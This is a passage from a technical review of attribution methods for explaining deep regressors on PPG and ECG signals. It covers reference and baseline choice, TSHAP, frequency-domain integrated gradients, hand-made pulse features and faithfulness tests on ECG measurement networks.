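For a patient with a transit time of 200 ms and a heart rate of 80, the model predicts 150 − 40 + 32 = 142 mmHg. The table shows explanations of this prediction against four invented references.

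| Reference | Transit time (ms) | Heart rate | Predicted pressure (mmHg) | Contribution of transit time | Contribution of heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population average | 250 | 70 | 128 | +10 | +4 |
| Patient's calibration reading | 210 | 60 | 132 | +2 | +8 |
| Average of patients predicted at 140 | 190 | 70 | 140 | −2 | +4 |
| A resting athlete | 200 | 45 | 128 | 0 | +14 |

Transit time contributes more than twice as much as heart rate when the baseline is the population average, but only a quarter as much when the baseline is the patient's own calibration reading. Both explanations are correct. The pulse wave travels faster in this patient than in most people, which accounts for most of the difference from the population. But transit time has barely changed since calibration, while the heart rate has gone up by 20 beats per minute. A doctor who wants to know why the reading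 has risen since calibration should look at what raised the heart rate, which could be something harmless, such as climbing stairs.

The athlete has the same predicted pressure as the population average, but the attributions are completely different. A reference value alone therefore doesn't determine an explanation, because many combinations of inputs give the same prediction. Letzgus and colleagues describe this problem for Shapley values and integrated gradients. They suggest averaging the explanations over many inputs that share the reference value, which reduces the bias from choosing any one input but takes more computation.

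When a calibration reading is the reference, the attributions explain the difference between the model's current prediction, 142 mmHg, and its prediction during calibration, 132 mmHg. If the cuff showed 138 mmHg during calibration, the contributions still add up to 10 mmHg, although the patient's pressure has apparently risen by only 4 mmHg.

### Why a distant reference can hide detail

Changing the reference only shifts the scores in a linear model, but in a non-linear model it can also change which parts of the model matter. Letzgus and colleagues illustrate this with an auction in which one bidder offers 1,100 and another 900, and the price is the higher bid. With a reference of zero, both bidders get credit for the price (Shapley values of 650 and 450). If the reference is instead the seller's minimum price of 1,000, only the first bidder gets credit for the extra 100.

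They found a similar effect in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. For a 96-year-old, nearly the whole face contributed to the prediction when the reference age was 10, but mainly the area around the eyes contributed when it was 80. A baby's hat began to contribute to a higher predicted age only as the reference age rose, possibly because the network treated it as white hair.

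Subtracting 128 from the network's output does not give layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) a new reference, because it changes only one constant in the last layer and leaves the map essentially the same. Letzgus and colleagues tried two other methods, retraining the network on the shifted target and rewriting its last layers without changing the output. On five small regression datasets, they measured how far the resulting scores were from Shapley values. Rewriting reduced the error by more than 22% compared with rescaling the original scores, and retraining reduced it by 17%. The agreement with Shapley values is still rough. On a diabetes-progression dataset, with a mid-range reference, the error after rewriting was 0.28 on a scale where random scores get 1.

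*XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) splits the prediction into ranges instead. With ranges of 40 mmHg, a prediction of 142 mmHg becomes 40 + 40 + 40 + 22, and the user can ask for an explanation of the last 22 alone. When applied to a regressor that rates wine, the method showed that price was the main difference between an excellent wine and a bad one, but hardly mattered between an excellent wine and a good one.

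### Choosing a baseline for a waveform

With raw waveforms, the user supplies a baseline signal, and the model's prediction for that signal becomes the reference value. A different baseline also changes the replacement values in SHAP. In integrated gradients, it can change both the distance from the baseline and the average gradient, the two factors that *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) distinguishes.

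#### A flat line

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline for which the model's score is near zero. A score near zero can mean no evidence for the class in a classifier, but in a blood pressure regressor it would mean a predicted pressure of about 0 mmHg, which no living patient has.

The baseline is often all zeros. *Compensated Integrated Gradients to Reliably Interpret EEG Classification* (2018) attributes this to the lack of a formal method for choosing a better one. But zero is not neutral for every model. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, trained classifiers on 49 two-class datasets and gave each an all-zero series. In 42 cases, the classifier was more than 95% confident of one class.

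A regressor can be just as misleading, because it outputs a number for any input. Suppose the blood pressure network never saw a flat line in training but outputs 95 mmHg for one. If the flat line is the baseline, the attributions for a prediction of 142 mmHg explain the 47 mmHg difference between the outputs for the patient and for what looks like a disconnected sensor. If the software rescales each window to a mean of zero, the flat line represents a pulse without beats, which is no more useful as a clinical comparison.

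#### An average signal

The average of the training data works reasonably well as a baseline for hand-made features, but it is harder to use with raw waveforms. PPG windows usually start at arbitrary points in the heartbeat, so averaging thousands of them cancels out the beats and leaves a nearly flat line. Aligning the beats first would preserve a pulse, though perhaps one that no patient has. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises the same concern about average weather states that never occur, and suggests alternatives such as a reference forecast. For a glucose regressor, the equivalent could be a stretch of steady readings at the patient's last value.

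The effect of choosing zero or the average as the baseline seems to depend on the data. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for four kinds of classifier on five datasets, one of them recordings of eye movements. Explanation quality was usually about the same with either baseline. The average did better in some of the exceptions, but for one classifier the two quality measures ranked the baselines differently. Such measures also replace parts of the signal, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the replacement values can change which attribution method ranks highest.

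#### Real recordings

Recordings from other patients give realistic reference predictions, and the user can choose recordings that fit the question. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show that for a non-linear model, explaining against one average input is not the same as averaging explanations against many real inputs. They recommend averaging the explanations. In an image classifier, an all-black baseline gave black pixels almost no credit, even where they seemed important. Using 1,000 random training images as baselines removed most of that bias.

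The amount of computation grows with the number of recordings. In preliminary tests, Papadeas and colleagues found that using random training samples brought only a marginal improvement and required much more computation. SHAP also has to splice together pieces of two recordings, so a beat may switch from one patient's signal to another's halfway through.

Other baselines remove more specific features of the signal. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* tests a baseline of random noise, with the mean and variance of the training data, on a depression classifier. The noise has roughly the amplitude of an EEG signal but none of its rhythms, so the comparison reflects temporal patterns more than the presence of a signal. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* uses a resting ECG as the baseline. This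 is a natural choice for a patient who is moving around, but the heart beats faster during exercise, so a sample-by-sample comparison can match the peak of one beat with the interval between two others.

### TSHAP: matching the background to the reference

Le Nguyen and Ifrim turn the choice of baseline into a rule. The average prediction over the background data should be close to the reference value r:

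average of f ≈ r

To explain why a model predicts 142 mmHg and not 120, a user would sample training recordings for which it predicts about 120. For a two-class classifier, the rule is to sample recordings whose average predicted probability is about 0.5.

Their attribution method, TSHAP, slides a window along the signal and treats the inside of the window as one feature and everything outside it as another. With only two features, an exact Shapley value takes four predictions:

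φ(w) = ½ [ f(x) − f(x with w replaced) + f(only w kept) − f ]

TSHAP averages this score over the background recordings, divides it by the window's length, and gives each time step the average over all windows that contain it. A second version, TSHAP ROI (regions of interest), joins neighbouring windows whose scores exceed 10% of the largest score and computes a single score for each joined region. Time steps outside these regions get zero.

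TSHAP scores are exact for each window, but they need not add up to the whole signal's effect on the prediction. Suppose a model adds 9 mmHg only when three separate waves are all present. A window around any one of them scores 4.5 mmHg, so the three scores add up to 13.5 mmHg, more than the model added. Anyone who wants to read TSHAP scores in mmHg should therefore check their sum against the total change in the prediction.

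#### Results

Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested the method on synthetic signals of 200 time steps, each with two bursts of sine waves and silence elsewhere. Their model was a hand-written program that counts cycles and adds the two frequencies, so they could define the correct attributions. Each time step in a burst should get that burst's frequency minus r/2. If the frequencies are 30 and 60, the scores are +30 and +60 for r = 0, and −10 and +20 for r = 80.

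They compared backgrounds only for the classifier version, which decides whether the sum of the frequencies exceeds 60. Cosine similarity measures how well the pattern of scores matches the correct one (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation).

| Background | Average probability of its predicted class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| Average of both class averages | 1.00 | 0.65 |
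| Average of training signals | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| All training signals | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Signal on the decision boundary | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The zero background did so badly because silence has a frequency of zero, which puts it well inside the lower class. When the signal being explained is also in that class, there is almost no difference to explain. The full training set did nearly as well as the ideal signal on the boundary, but took about 6 seconds instead of 0.07.

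For the regressor, the background was silence for r = 0 and signals with totals between 75 and 85 for r = 80. F1 combines the share of highlighted time steps that are relevant with the share of relevant time steps that the method finds. WindowSHAP is an earlier method that also groups neighbouring time steps.

| Method | Cosine, r = 0 | F1, r = 0 | Cosine, r = 80 | F1, r = 80 | Seconds, r = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
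| TSHAP, windows | 0.922 | 0.687 | 0.941 | 0.668 | 0.55 |
| TSHAP ROI | 0.885 | 0.851 | 0.916 | 0.877 | 0.55 |
| WindowSHAP, sliding | 0.923 | 0.735 | 0.944 | 0.719 | 3.05 |
| WindowSHAP, dynamic | 0.867 | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.841 | 19.98 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.769 | 0.720 | 0.841 | 0.767 | 2.09 |
| Random scores | 0.015 | 0.293 | −0.019 | 0.276 | 0.00 |

TSHAP is about as accurate as the best versions of WindowSHAP and considerably faster. The window version of TSHAP wrongly attributes some of the output to nearby silent parts of the signal. TSHAP ROI mostly avoids this, but it misses 25% of the relevant time steps for r = 0 and 19% for r = 80.

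These results support the background rule less directly for regressors than for classifiers, since every regression test used a matching background. They also don't test the unit of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten would change neither the cosine similarity nor F1. Le Nguyen and Ifrim acknowledge that they evaluated regression only on synthetic data.

In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) later tested TSHAP on real data by deleting the highest-scoring points and measuring how much the model's loss grew. On a regressor that forecasts load on an electrical transformer, TSHAP ranked second of six methods with 24.4, behind their own method with 26.5 and ahead of KernelSHAP with 10.3. On a classifier of normal and abnormal ECGs, it tied for fourth.

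### Does the choice of reference make attributions arbitrary?

If changing the reference can reverse a ranking, developers could pick the reference that makes their model look best. A company that sells transit-time sensors might explain the 142 mmHg output against the population average, where transit time contributes 10 mmHg, without mentioning that it contributes only 2 mmHg against the calibration reading. A default reference doesn't solve the problem, because whoever wrote the software chose it without knowing the clinical question.

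Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, reply that a SHAP score is an average of comparisons with individual references, so users should choose those references deliberately. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites social science research which found that everyday explanations also make comparisons, in the form "Why P rather than Q?" Merrick and Taly give the example of a student who gets a B+ and wants to know what separates the work from an A−. A comparison with the whole class would help that student less.

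Chen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts death within fifteen years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. An epidemiologist would probably find the second comparison more useful, and it highlights something he can change.

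Even after the user has specified the question, an explanation can still be wrong, but researchers can test it. *XpertAI* does this for a network that estimates age from faces. For people with a predicted age above 77, an explanation relative to a reference age of 77 showed that the mouth made them look younger, which an ordinary explanation did not show. When the researchers replaced the mouths with the mouth of an average, younger face, the predicted age rose in many cases, as the explanation relative to 77 implied. Across five regression datasets, explanations for a specific output range did between 2% and 51% better in perturbation tests than ordinary ones.

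The freedom to choose a reference is therefore not a flaw in itself, but the reply works only if the comparison is specific enough. The athlete in the table shows that "Why 142 rather than 128?" is too vague, because the user has to say whose 128 mmHg it is. A broad group of references can also hide an effect, because positive and negative contributions cancel, as they do in averages over patients. In a regressor for hourly bike rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day contributed an average of only 3 rentals to a prediction of 210, although it was the largest contribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons.

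Attributions should change when the user asks a different question, but not when the software draws another random sample from the same population. Merrick and Taly used 100 random references to estimate the contribution of the hour at −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. When they used the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0 and 5. Kim and Park changed the background set ten times for one example from each of four datasets, two with classifiers and two with regressors. KernelSHAP's maps changed the most, while TSHAP's stayed fairly similar.

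## Whether to explain time points, waveform features or frequencies

Besides a reference, the user has to choose the units of an explanation, which are the parts of the input that receive scores. For a network that reads raw samples, the default unit is a single sample. A 10-second PPG window then gets 1,250 scores, and the explanation might be that sample 137 added 0.2 beats per minute to the predicted heart rate.

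An importance score for a single PPG sample is hard to use because the sample's value combines the heartbeat with other influences, such as a swinging arm, and the score does not show which of them mattered. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2026) contrasts this with photographs, where an object in front hides the one behind it, so each pixel belongs to one object.

A rhythm also has no single location in the signal. Heart rate, for example, depends on the time between beats. Even when an event has a location, the value of one sample means little without its neighbours. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows an ECG beat in which two samples have the same amplitude but lie in different waves, so a cardiologist would interpret them differently.

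### A network that separates 1 Hz from 4 Hz

Kechris and colleagues built a small classifier by hand so they would know exactly how it works. Its inputs are pure cosine waves, with frequencies around 1 Hz in one class and around 4 Hz in the other. The network has two filters, one that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and one that passes frequencies above it. After each filter, the network sets negative values to zero and averages the result over time. A 1 Hz wave passes only the first filter, so the first output is high and the second is close to zero.

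If the wave has amplitude a and the filter multiplies its frequency by b, the output is

f(x) = ab / π

because a cosine with its negative half set to zero has an average of 1/π times its height. The timing of the peaks makes no difference.

Integrated gradients on the time samples still gives a striped map, with high scores recurring in every cycle. The scores add up to the right total, but nobody could tell from them that the network separates frequencies at 2.5 Hz. In a map over frequencies, the full score falls on 1 Hz for one input and on 4 Hz for the other.

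This result shows little about the network, because with an all-zero signal as the baseline, every frequency missing from the input scores zero. The only frequency present therefore gets all the credit, whatever the network does with it. The size of the score is more informative. When Kechris and colleagues fed in waves of many frequencies, the scores followed how strongly each filter passes each frequency.

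### Integrated gradients in other coordinates

Their method, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, works with any transform T that is differentiable and has a differentiable inverse. The Fourier transform, for example, turns a signal x into a list z = T(x) with one complex number per frequency, which contains the amplitude and phase. The score of coordinate i is

Rᵢ = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[ ∂(f ∘ T⁻¹)/∂zᵢ × (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) ] dα

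where z′ is the transformed baseline, Re takes the real part, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For transforms with real-valued output, the formula reduces to ordinary integrated gradients in the new coordinates.

At each step from the baseline to the input, software converts the transformed point back into a signal, runs the unchanged network on it, and computes the gradient through the network and the inverse transform. The method preserves completeness, so the frequency scores of a heart rate regressor are in beats per minute and add up to the same total as its time scores.

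With a linear transform such as the Fourier transform, a straight line between two spectra is also a straight line between the two signals. The network therefore receives the same intermediate signals as in ordinary integrated gradients, and the only difference is that the total attribution is divided among frequencies instead of time points. Kechris and colleagues, who used a flat line as the baseline throughout, show that their Fourier scores match those of virtual inspection layers, an earlier technique that converts finished time scores into frequency scores. Switching from time points to frequencies therefore cannot fix a bad baseline.

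### Heart rate from a wrist sensor

Kechris and colleagues applied the method to KID-PPG, a deep regressor that estimates heart rate from a wrist PPG. A clean pulse has a strong component at the heart's frequency and a weaker one at twice that frequency. In a window where the regressor was off by 0.93 beats per minute (BPM), these two frequencies had the highest scores. In another window, where it was off by 26.78 BPM, the high scores fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart, which the researchers attribute to interference such as motion. A reader could not recognise such a difference in the time maps of the same two windows.

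Kechris and colleagues conclude that the frequency map shows whether a prediction is trustworthy, but someone has to know the true heart rate to recognise the heart's frequency in the map. A runner who takes 150 steps a minute can produce a peak at 2.5 Hz, the same frequency as a heart rate of 150 beats per minute. The map is therefore more useful to a developer with reference recordings than to a clinician who has only the prediction.

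They also ran perturbation tests on recordings from 15 people, either deleting the highest-scoring frequencies or samples or keeping only those. If the scores are faithful, deleting the top features should change the predicted heart rate a lot, and keeping only the top features should change it little. The table gives the average change in BPM.

| Test | Features chosen by | Top 3% | Top 25% | Top 50% |
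|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Frequency scores | 66.39 | 133.56 | 127.13 |
| Delete | Time scores | 10.13 | 50.86 | 104.84 |
| Delete | Chance (frequencies) | 8.53 | 37.03 | 68.34 |
| Keep only | Frequency scores | 37.98 | 20.08 | 9.86 |
| Keep only | Time scores | 94.58 | 57.27 | 58.61 |
| Keep only | Chance (frequencies) | 123.71 | 100.39 | 66.67 |

The frequency scores clearly beat random frequencies, so they reflect something the network uses. The comparison with time scores is less fair, because a pulse concentrates its energy in a few frequencies but spreads it over all its samples. Deleting 3% of the frequencies can remove most of the heartbeat, while deleting 3% of the samples leaves most of every beat intact. A tougher control than random frequencies would be to delete the strongest frequencies in the signal, chosen without using the network.

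The altered signals were also probably unlike anything in the training data, because a shift of 133.56 BPM would take a heart rate of 80 below zero or above 210.

Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis for a seizure classifier, separating a multichannel EEG into sources such as epileptic activity and muscle tension. Deleting the highest-scoring source changed the seizure probability by 0.178 on average, compared with 0.008 for a random source. This is the cleaner comparison because both deletions removed exactly one source.

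### Frequencies suit some targets better than others

Frequencies are a natural choice for explaining heart rate models because heart rate is itself a frequency. A blood pressure regressor may instead depend on a brief event, such as the dicrotic notch. Such an event spreads over many frequencies, so a Fourier map would split its importance score among them and hide where in the beat it happened. Kechris and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen transform can produce clean-looking but misleading maps.

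Time-frequency transforms are a compromise between time points and frequencies. The short-time Fourier transform cuts the signal into pieces and computes the frequencies in each. A 10-second piece can separate frequencies 0.1 Hz (6 BPM) apart, while a 1-second piece can separate only those 1 Hz (60 BPM) apart. Wavelet transforms use long pieces for slow components and short pieces for fast ones.

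Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, compared explanations based on one short-time Fourier transform and two wavelet transforms. Their method, XACT, multiplies each time-frequency coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, converts the result back into a signal, and adjusts the numbers until as many as possible are near zero while the prediction stays the same. For one EEG recording of REM sleep, all three versions highlighted activity near 5 Hz about 10 seconds in, but only the two wavelet versions also highlighted faster activity around 27 seconds. The classifier and the recording were the same, so how a reader explains the prediction would depend on the transform.

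Frehr and colleagues note that fast activity of this kind occurs in REM sleep, which makes the extra region plausible but does not show that the classifier used it. Their quantitative tests also did not establish which method is better. On sleep EEG with the short-time Fourier transform, FreqRISE did better than XACT when they restored the top-ranked coefficients first (0.92 vs. 0.72, where 1 is best), but its importance scores were spread almost evenly over the whole map, which is hard to read. Frehr and colleagues advise caution with such test results because the average probability of the correct class reached 0.95 with only part of the signal restored, although the classifier is right only 80% of the time.

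### Parts of the heartbeat

Cardiologists read an ECG as a sequence of waves. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* therefore adds up sample scores over parts of the heartbeat. It explains a classifier that recognises seven activities, from sitting to running, with 98.5% accuracy in three-lead ECGs from 54 people.

The baseline is a resting ECG, but two recordings rarely start at the same point in the heartbeat. Without alignment, integrated gradients could compare a P wave with a QRS complex, the tall spike that marks the contraction of the ventricles. The method therefore shifts the baseline b by up to one heartbeat and keeps the shift s that maximises its overlap with the recording t:

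| Σₖ tₖ bₖ₊ₛ |

When the baseline runs past the end of a heartbeat, it wraps around to the start. After computing integrated gradients, the method divides the time from each QRS peak to the next into four equal parts and adds up the scores in each. The parts roughly match the ST segment, T wave, P wave and PQ segment.

The T and P parts had the highest scores for almost every activity, and the QRS complex scored low. The paper's explanation is that exercise changes the QRS complex least, but the alignment could produce the same pattern. The overlap is usually greatest when the tallest peaks coincide, which brings the QRS complex close to its baseline values. Integrated gradients gives low scores to samples near their baseline values, however much the classifier relies on them.

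Shifting also cannot correct for the faster heartbeat during exercise. The label "T wave" covers everything in that quarter of the beat, including noise from muscles. The paper suggests that the classifier uses motion noise in the lead across the chest. Its evaluation includes only maps and summed scores, not a deletion test, so it is unclear whether the classifier depends on the P and T waves themselves. The procedure would work the same way on a regressor.

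### Hand-made features of the pulse

When a model uses hand-made features, the units of explanation have names before the model is trained. *Beat-to-Beat Blood Pressure Estimation by Photoplethysmography and Its Interpretation* (Fleischhauer, Feldheiser and Zaunseder, 2022) trained a regressor made of decision trees on about 260,000 beats from 273 people, with 15 features per beat. Each beat was first fitted with the sum of two smooth humps, a step known as pulse decomposition. The height, position and width of each hump gave six features. Most of the others describe the overall shape of the beat or its frequencies. One, b/a, compares the first two waves in the second derivative of the pulse.

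The regressor's MAE for systolic pressure was 9.46 mmHg on people who were not in the training data, and 6.37 mmHg when the same people could appear in both sets. The features with the largest average absolute SHAP scores on the separated test set were:

| Feature | Average absolute SHAP score (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| Skewness (asymmetry of the beat's values) | 4.96 |
| Standard deviation of the beat's values | 3.38 |
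| Position of the second hump | 3.26 |
| b/a | 3.06 |

A physiologist can use this table, which shows that higher skewness goes with lower predicted pressure and higher b/a with higher predicted pressure. The scores also cover all of the regressor's inputs.

Fleischhauer and colleagues then looked separately at beats with errors more than twice the average, and found that b/a became the most important feature. They suspect measurement error, because small mistakes in fitting the steep rise of the pulse cause large mistakes in its second derivative. A high score for b/a may therefore mean that the software measured the pulse badly, which a developer could check by looking at the fit.

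The features are readable, but 11 of the 15 describe the fitted curve rather than the recorded beat, so the regressor receives none of the detail that the curve's two humps cannot reproduce. An explanation of the regressor can therefore be complete without showing whether that detail carries information about blood pressure.

Hand-made features can also be hard to interpret. *Blood Pressure Estimation for Hemodynamic Monitoring Using Reduced Photoplethysmography Features* (Lee, Sujanyal and colleagues, 2026) started with 201 features from 100 intensive care patients and kept 30 for each pressure they estimated. After calibration with one reference reading per patient, the tree-based regressor had an MAE of 8.61 mmHg for systolic pressure and 3.50 mmHg for mean arterial pressure. One of the main features for mean pressure was the "IMF3 energy ratio", the share of the signal's energy in the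 third of several oscillations that an algorithm extracts from it. Lee and colleagues say it may reflect slow changes in blood vessel tension, but few clinicians could judge whether a given value makes sense. Preprocessing and extracting all 201 features also took 107 seconds for each 35-second segment, although the regressor needed only milliseconds.

### A hybrid model with one explained branch

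Yi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized and Explainable Blood Pressure Estimation from PPG via Hybrid CNN–Morphological Features*, tried to combine the accuracy of a deep network with interpretable features. In their regressor, a convolutional network turns 10 seconds of raw PPG into 128 numbers, and a smaller network turns ten hand-made features into another 128. The final layers compute systolic and diastolic pressure from all 256.

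They tested it on 100 people without hypertension, first with a separate model for each person and then with models applied to people outside their training data. For the personal models, they divided each recording into five consecutive blocks and left gaps of about eight minutes around the test block to prevent leakage between neighbouring windows. The table gives the MAE for systolic pressure in mmHg.

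| Input | Personal models | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Raw waveform | 6.70 | 9.14 |
| Raw waveform and ten conventional features | 3.99 | 9.03 |
| Raw waveform and ten new features | 3.77 | 8.73 |

Adding the new features cut the error of the personal models by 44%, but conventional features accounted for most of that reduction. For new people, the error fell by only 0.41 mmHg, and Yi and colleagues say these errors are still too large for practical use. All the features come from the same PPG as the raw input, so they add no new measurement. They probably help because the network doesn't have to learn useful quantities from one person's limited data.

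Yi and colleagues apply SHAP only to the ten hand-made features and report no scores for the raw-waveform branch. The slope after the dicrotic notch ranks first, followed by the size of the upstroke and the irregularity of the end of the beat. Yi and colleagues conclude that a few features account for most of the model's predictive power, but ranking the ten features against each other cannot show this because it leaves out the raw-waveform branch.

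Suppose the model predicts 128 mmHg, 10 mmHg above the reference, and the ten features contribute 4 mmHg. The other 6 mmHg must come from the waveform branch, and a ranking like the published one would look the same if they came from a sensor artefact. The accuracy table does not show how much the waveform branch matters, because it includes no model with the features alone. A direct check would be to keep the ten features fixed, feed in the raw waveform from another moment, and measure how far the prediction moves. Until someone does this, the analysis explains only one branch and does not justify calling the whole model explained.

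Even within the explained branch, feature names can mislead. Yi and colleagues link the upstroke feature to the heart's output and the elasticity of the arteries, but it is the sum of all slopes from the start of the beat to its peak, which for a steadily rising pulse is proportional to the pulse's height. Their top-ranked feature is the average slope after the notch. Another feature, the "slope recovery ratio", is the change in height after the notch divided by the time it takes, which by their formulas is almost the same quantity. Yet it ranks near the bottom, so a reader could draw opposite conclusions about how much this slope matters.

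### Measuring what the features miss

Features are readable because people chose them, and for the same reason an explanation based on them can miss whatever a network found in the raw signal by itself. *GRAIL* offers a way to measure the gap. It describes each named part of an ECG, such as the P wave, by a few features like its level, trend and peak. A generator can then rebuild a realistic signal from those features. The part of the output that the features fail to reproduce is the residual:

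ρ = f(x) − v(N)

Here f(x) is the network's output for the real recording, and v(N) is its average output for signals rebuilt from all the measured features. If a blood pressure regressor predicted 142 mmHg for the real pulse and an average of 137 mmHg for the rebuilt ones, the residual of 5 mmHg would depend on something other than the measured features. A large residual should be investigated, but it doesn't prove that the network uses a hidden detail, because a poor generator can also cause one.

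Menadjiev and colleagues then give the leftover shape of each region its own score, which brings the residual to zero. This makes the total correct, but the new score shows only where the missing information lies, much like a saliency map.

Their method can also score inputs that are not part of the signal, which a map drawn only over the signal would leave out. In a classifier that detects thickening of the left ventricle from an ECG, age and sex, the patient's age had a larger average score than any wave, including the QRS complex that cardiologists mainly use for this diagnosis.

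The quality of the explanation depends on finding the right regions. On one set of ECGs, the correlation between the scores and the effect of replacing each region was 0.83 when cardiologists marked the regions, but 0.50 when software found them. All the *GRAIL* experiments used classifiers, so nobody yet knows how large the residual would be for a blood pressure regressor. Menadjiev and colleagues also have not yet tested whether clinicians find the explanations useful.

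## Testing faithfulness where the right answer is known

Nobody knows which part of a pulse wave a blood pressure network should use, so there is no correct map to compare its explanations with. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network to predict a quantity whose location in the signal is known. The height of an ECG's T wave, for example, is a voltage that a person can read at one point in each beat. A network that predicts this height accurately presumably uses the T wave, so a faithful map should highlight it.

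A method that fails such a test is hard to trust on blood pressure, where a wrong map would be much harder to notice. Passing is weaker evidence that the method can be trusted there, because the information about pressure may lie in the shape of the whole pulse rather than in a single wave.

### Seven ECG measurements

Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, trained regression models to estimate seven standard measurements from twelve-lead ECGs. They used recordings from 8,939 Danish adults for training and from 6,667 others for the final test, and took the correct values from a commercial ECG program. The targets are heart rate, three durations, and three voltages in one chest lead. The durations are the PR interval (from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex), the QRS duration (the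 length of that complex), and the QT interval (from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave). The voltages are the heights of the T wave and the R peak (the top of the QRS complex), and the level at the J point, where the QRS complex ends.

In one version of the experiment, each network received a median beat, a 1.2-second composite of all the beats in a recording. The ECG machine centres these median beats, so a network could have learned the approximate position of each wave without detecting the wave itself. Hicks and colleagues therefore shifted each median beat at random by up to 40 ms.

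They drew maps with a modified Grad-CAM. As a check that does not involve maps, they also replaced the P wave, the QRS complex or the T wave with a straight line in every lead and measured how much the error grew. The table gives the MAE on the test recordings.

| Target | Always guessing the mean | Intact beat | P wave blanked | QRS complex blanked | T wave blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT interval (ms) | 21.7 | 3.13 | 3.20 | 31.76 | 47.35 |
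| PR interval (ms) | 17.6 | 2.73 | 32.95 | 40.55 | 3.84 |
| QRS duration (ms) | 9.0 | 2.58 | 3.99 | 40.55 | 3.50 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 8.6 | 1.57 | 2.92 | 3.62 | 4.79 |
| J-point level (µV) | 22.2 | 5.77 | 6.43 | 23.07 | 8.62 |
| T-wave height (µV) | 129 | 5.80 | 6.13 | 8.70 | 339.04 |
| R-peak height (µV) | 413 | 8.35 | 8.64 | 927.38 | 10.48 |

For the wave heights, the maps highlighted the peak of the correct wave, and replacing that wave with a straight line greatly increased the error. For T-wave height, the error rose from 5.80 to 339 µV, far worse than guessing the mean. The network was probably still measuring its input correctly, because the typical T wave in these recordings is 327 µV high, and measuring the straight line as about zero would produce an error of about that size.

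The map for the PR interval is less convincing. It also highlighted the T wave, although the PR interval ends before the T wave begins. Blanking the T wave raised the error only from 2.73 to 3.84 ms, so the predictions moved on average by at least 1.11 ms (the difference between the two errors) and at most 6.57 ms (their sum). Blanking the P wave moved them by at least 30 ms on average, more than four times as far.

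Hicks and colleagues suggest that the network uses the whole ECG to narrow its search, since maps from earlier layers highlighted the later part of the beat more strongly. Another possible explanation is Grad-CAM itself, which assumes that a position in the last convolutional layer corresponds to the same position in the signal. But these networks apply sixteen convolutions in a row, each covering 50 positions, so a value in the last layer can carry information from most of the beat. A high activation at the T wave's position could contain information about the P wave.

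(The errors for the PR interval and the QRS duration without the QRS complex are identical down to their standard deviations, 40.55 ± 5.88 ms. One of them is probably a copying mistake, but this does not affect the comparison between the P and T waves.)

Heart rate shows that the expected answer can itself be wrong. Cardiologists measure heart rate from the time between beats, which a single median beat doesn't contain. Yet the network predicted heart rate to within 1.57 beats per minute on average, and its predictions were still much better than guessing the mean when any one wave was blanked. It must have combined several clues within the beat, perhaps including the QT interval, which shortens as the heart speeds up. A map that highlighted these clues would have failed a test based on the time between beats.

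Hicks and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to a question without a known answer. They trained a classifier that predicts a person's sex from the ECG with 88.8% accuracy, and the maps highlighted the downslope of the R wave. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when they blanked the QRS complex, compared with 79.8% for the T wave and 87.5% for the P wave. This supports the QRS complex as the main source of information, but it doesn't isolate the role of the downslope, because blanking the complex removed the upslope too.

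### Four methods on the same networks

Hicks and colleagues judged their maps by eye. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) used the same idea quantitatively to compare gradient saliency, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM. They trained a small convolutional network and a much deeper one on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs, to predict the height of the P wave, the R peak or the T wave, which gave six experiments. Each network received 2.5 seconds of signal and had twelve outputs, one for the height in each lead.

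Spatial specificity measures whether the attributions fall in the right lead:

sˡ = ‖aˡₗ‖ / Σᵢ ‖aˡᵢ‖

Here aˡᵢ is the series of scores in lead i for the prediction about lead l, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A map confined to the correct lead gets 1, while one with equally strong scores in all 12 leads gets 1/12, or about 0.08.

Temporal specificity describes where in the beat the attributions fall. Wagner and colleagues cut out each beat from 300 ms before the R peak to 500 ms after it, and computed the average strength of the scores at each time τ:

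t(τ) = (1/12) Σₗ (1/B) Σ_b ‖aˡ_b(τ)‖

where B is the number of beats and aˡ_b(τ) contains the scores of all twelve leads at time τ in beat b. Despite its name, this is a curve with 80 points rather than a single number. For a network that predicts T-wave height, it should peak at the T wave.

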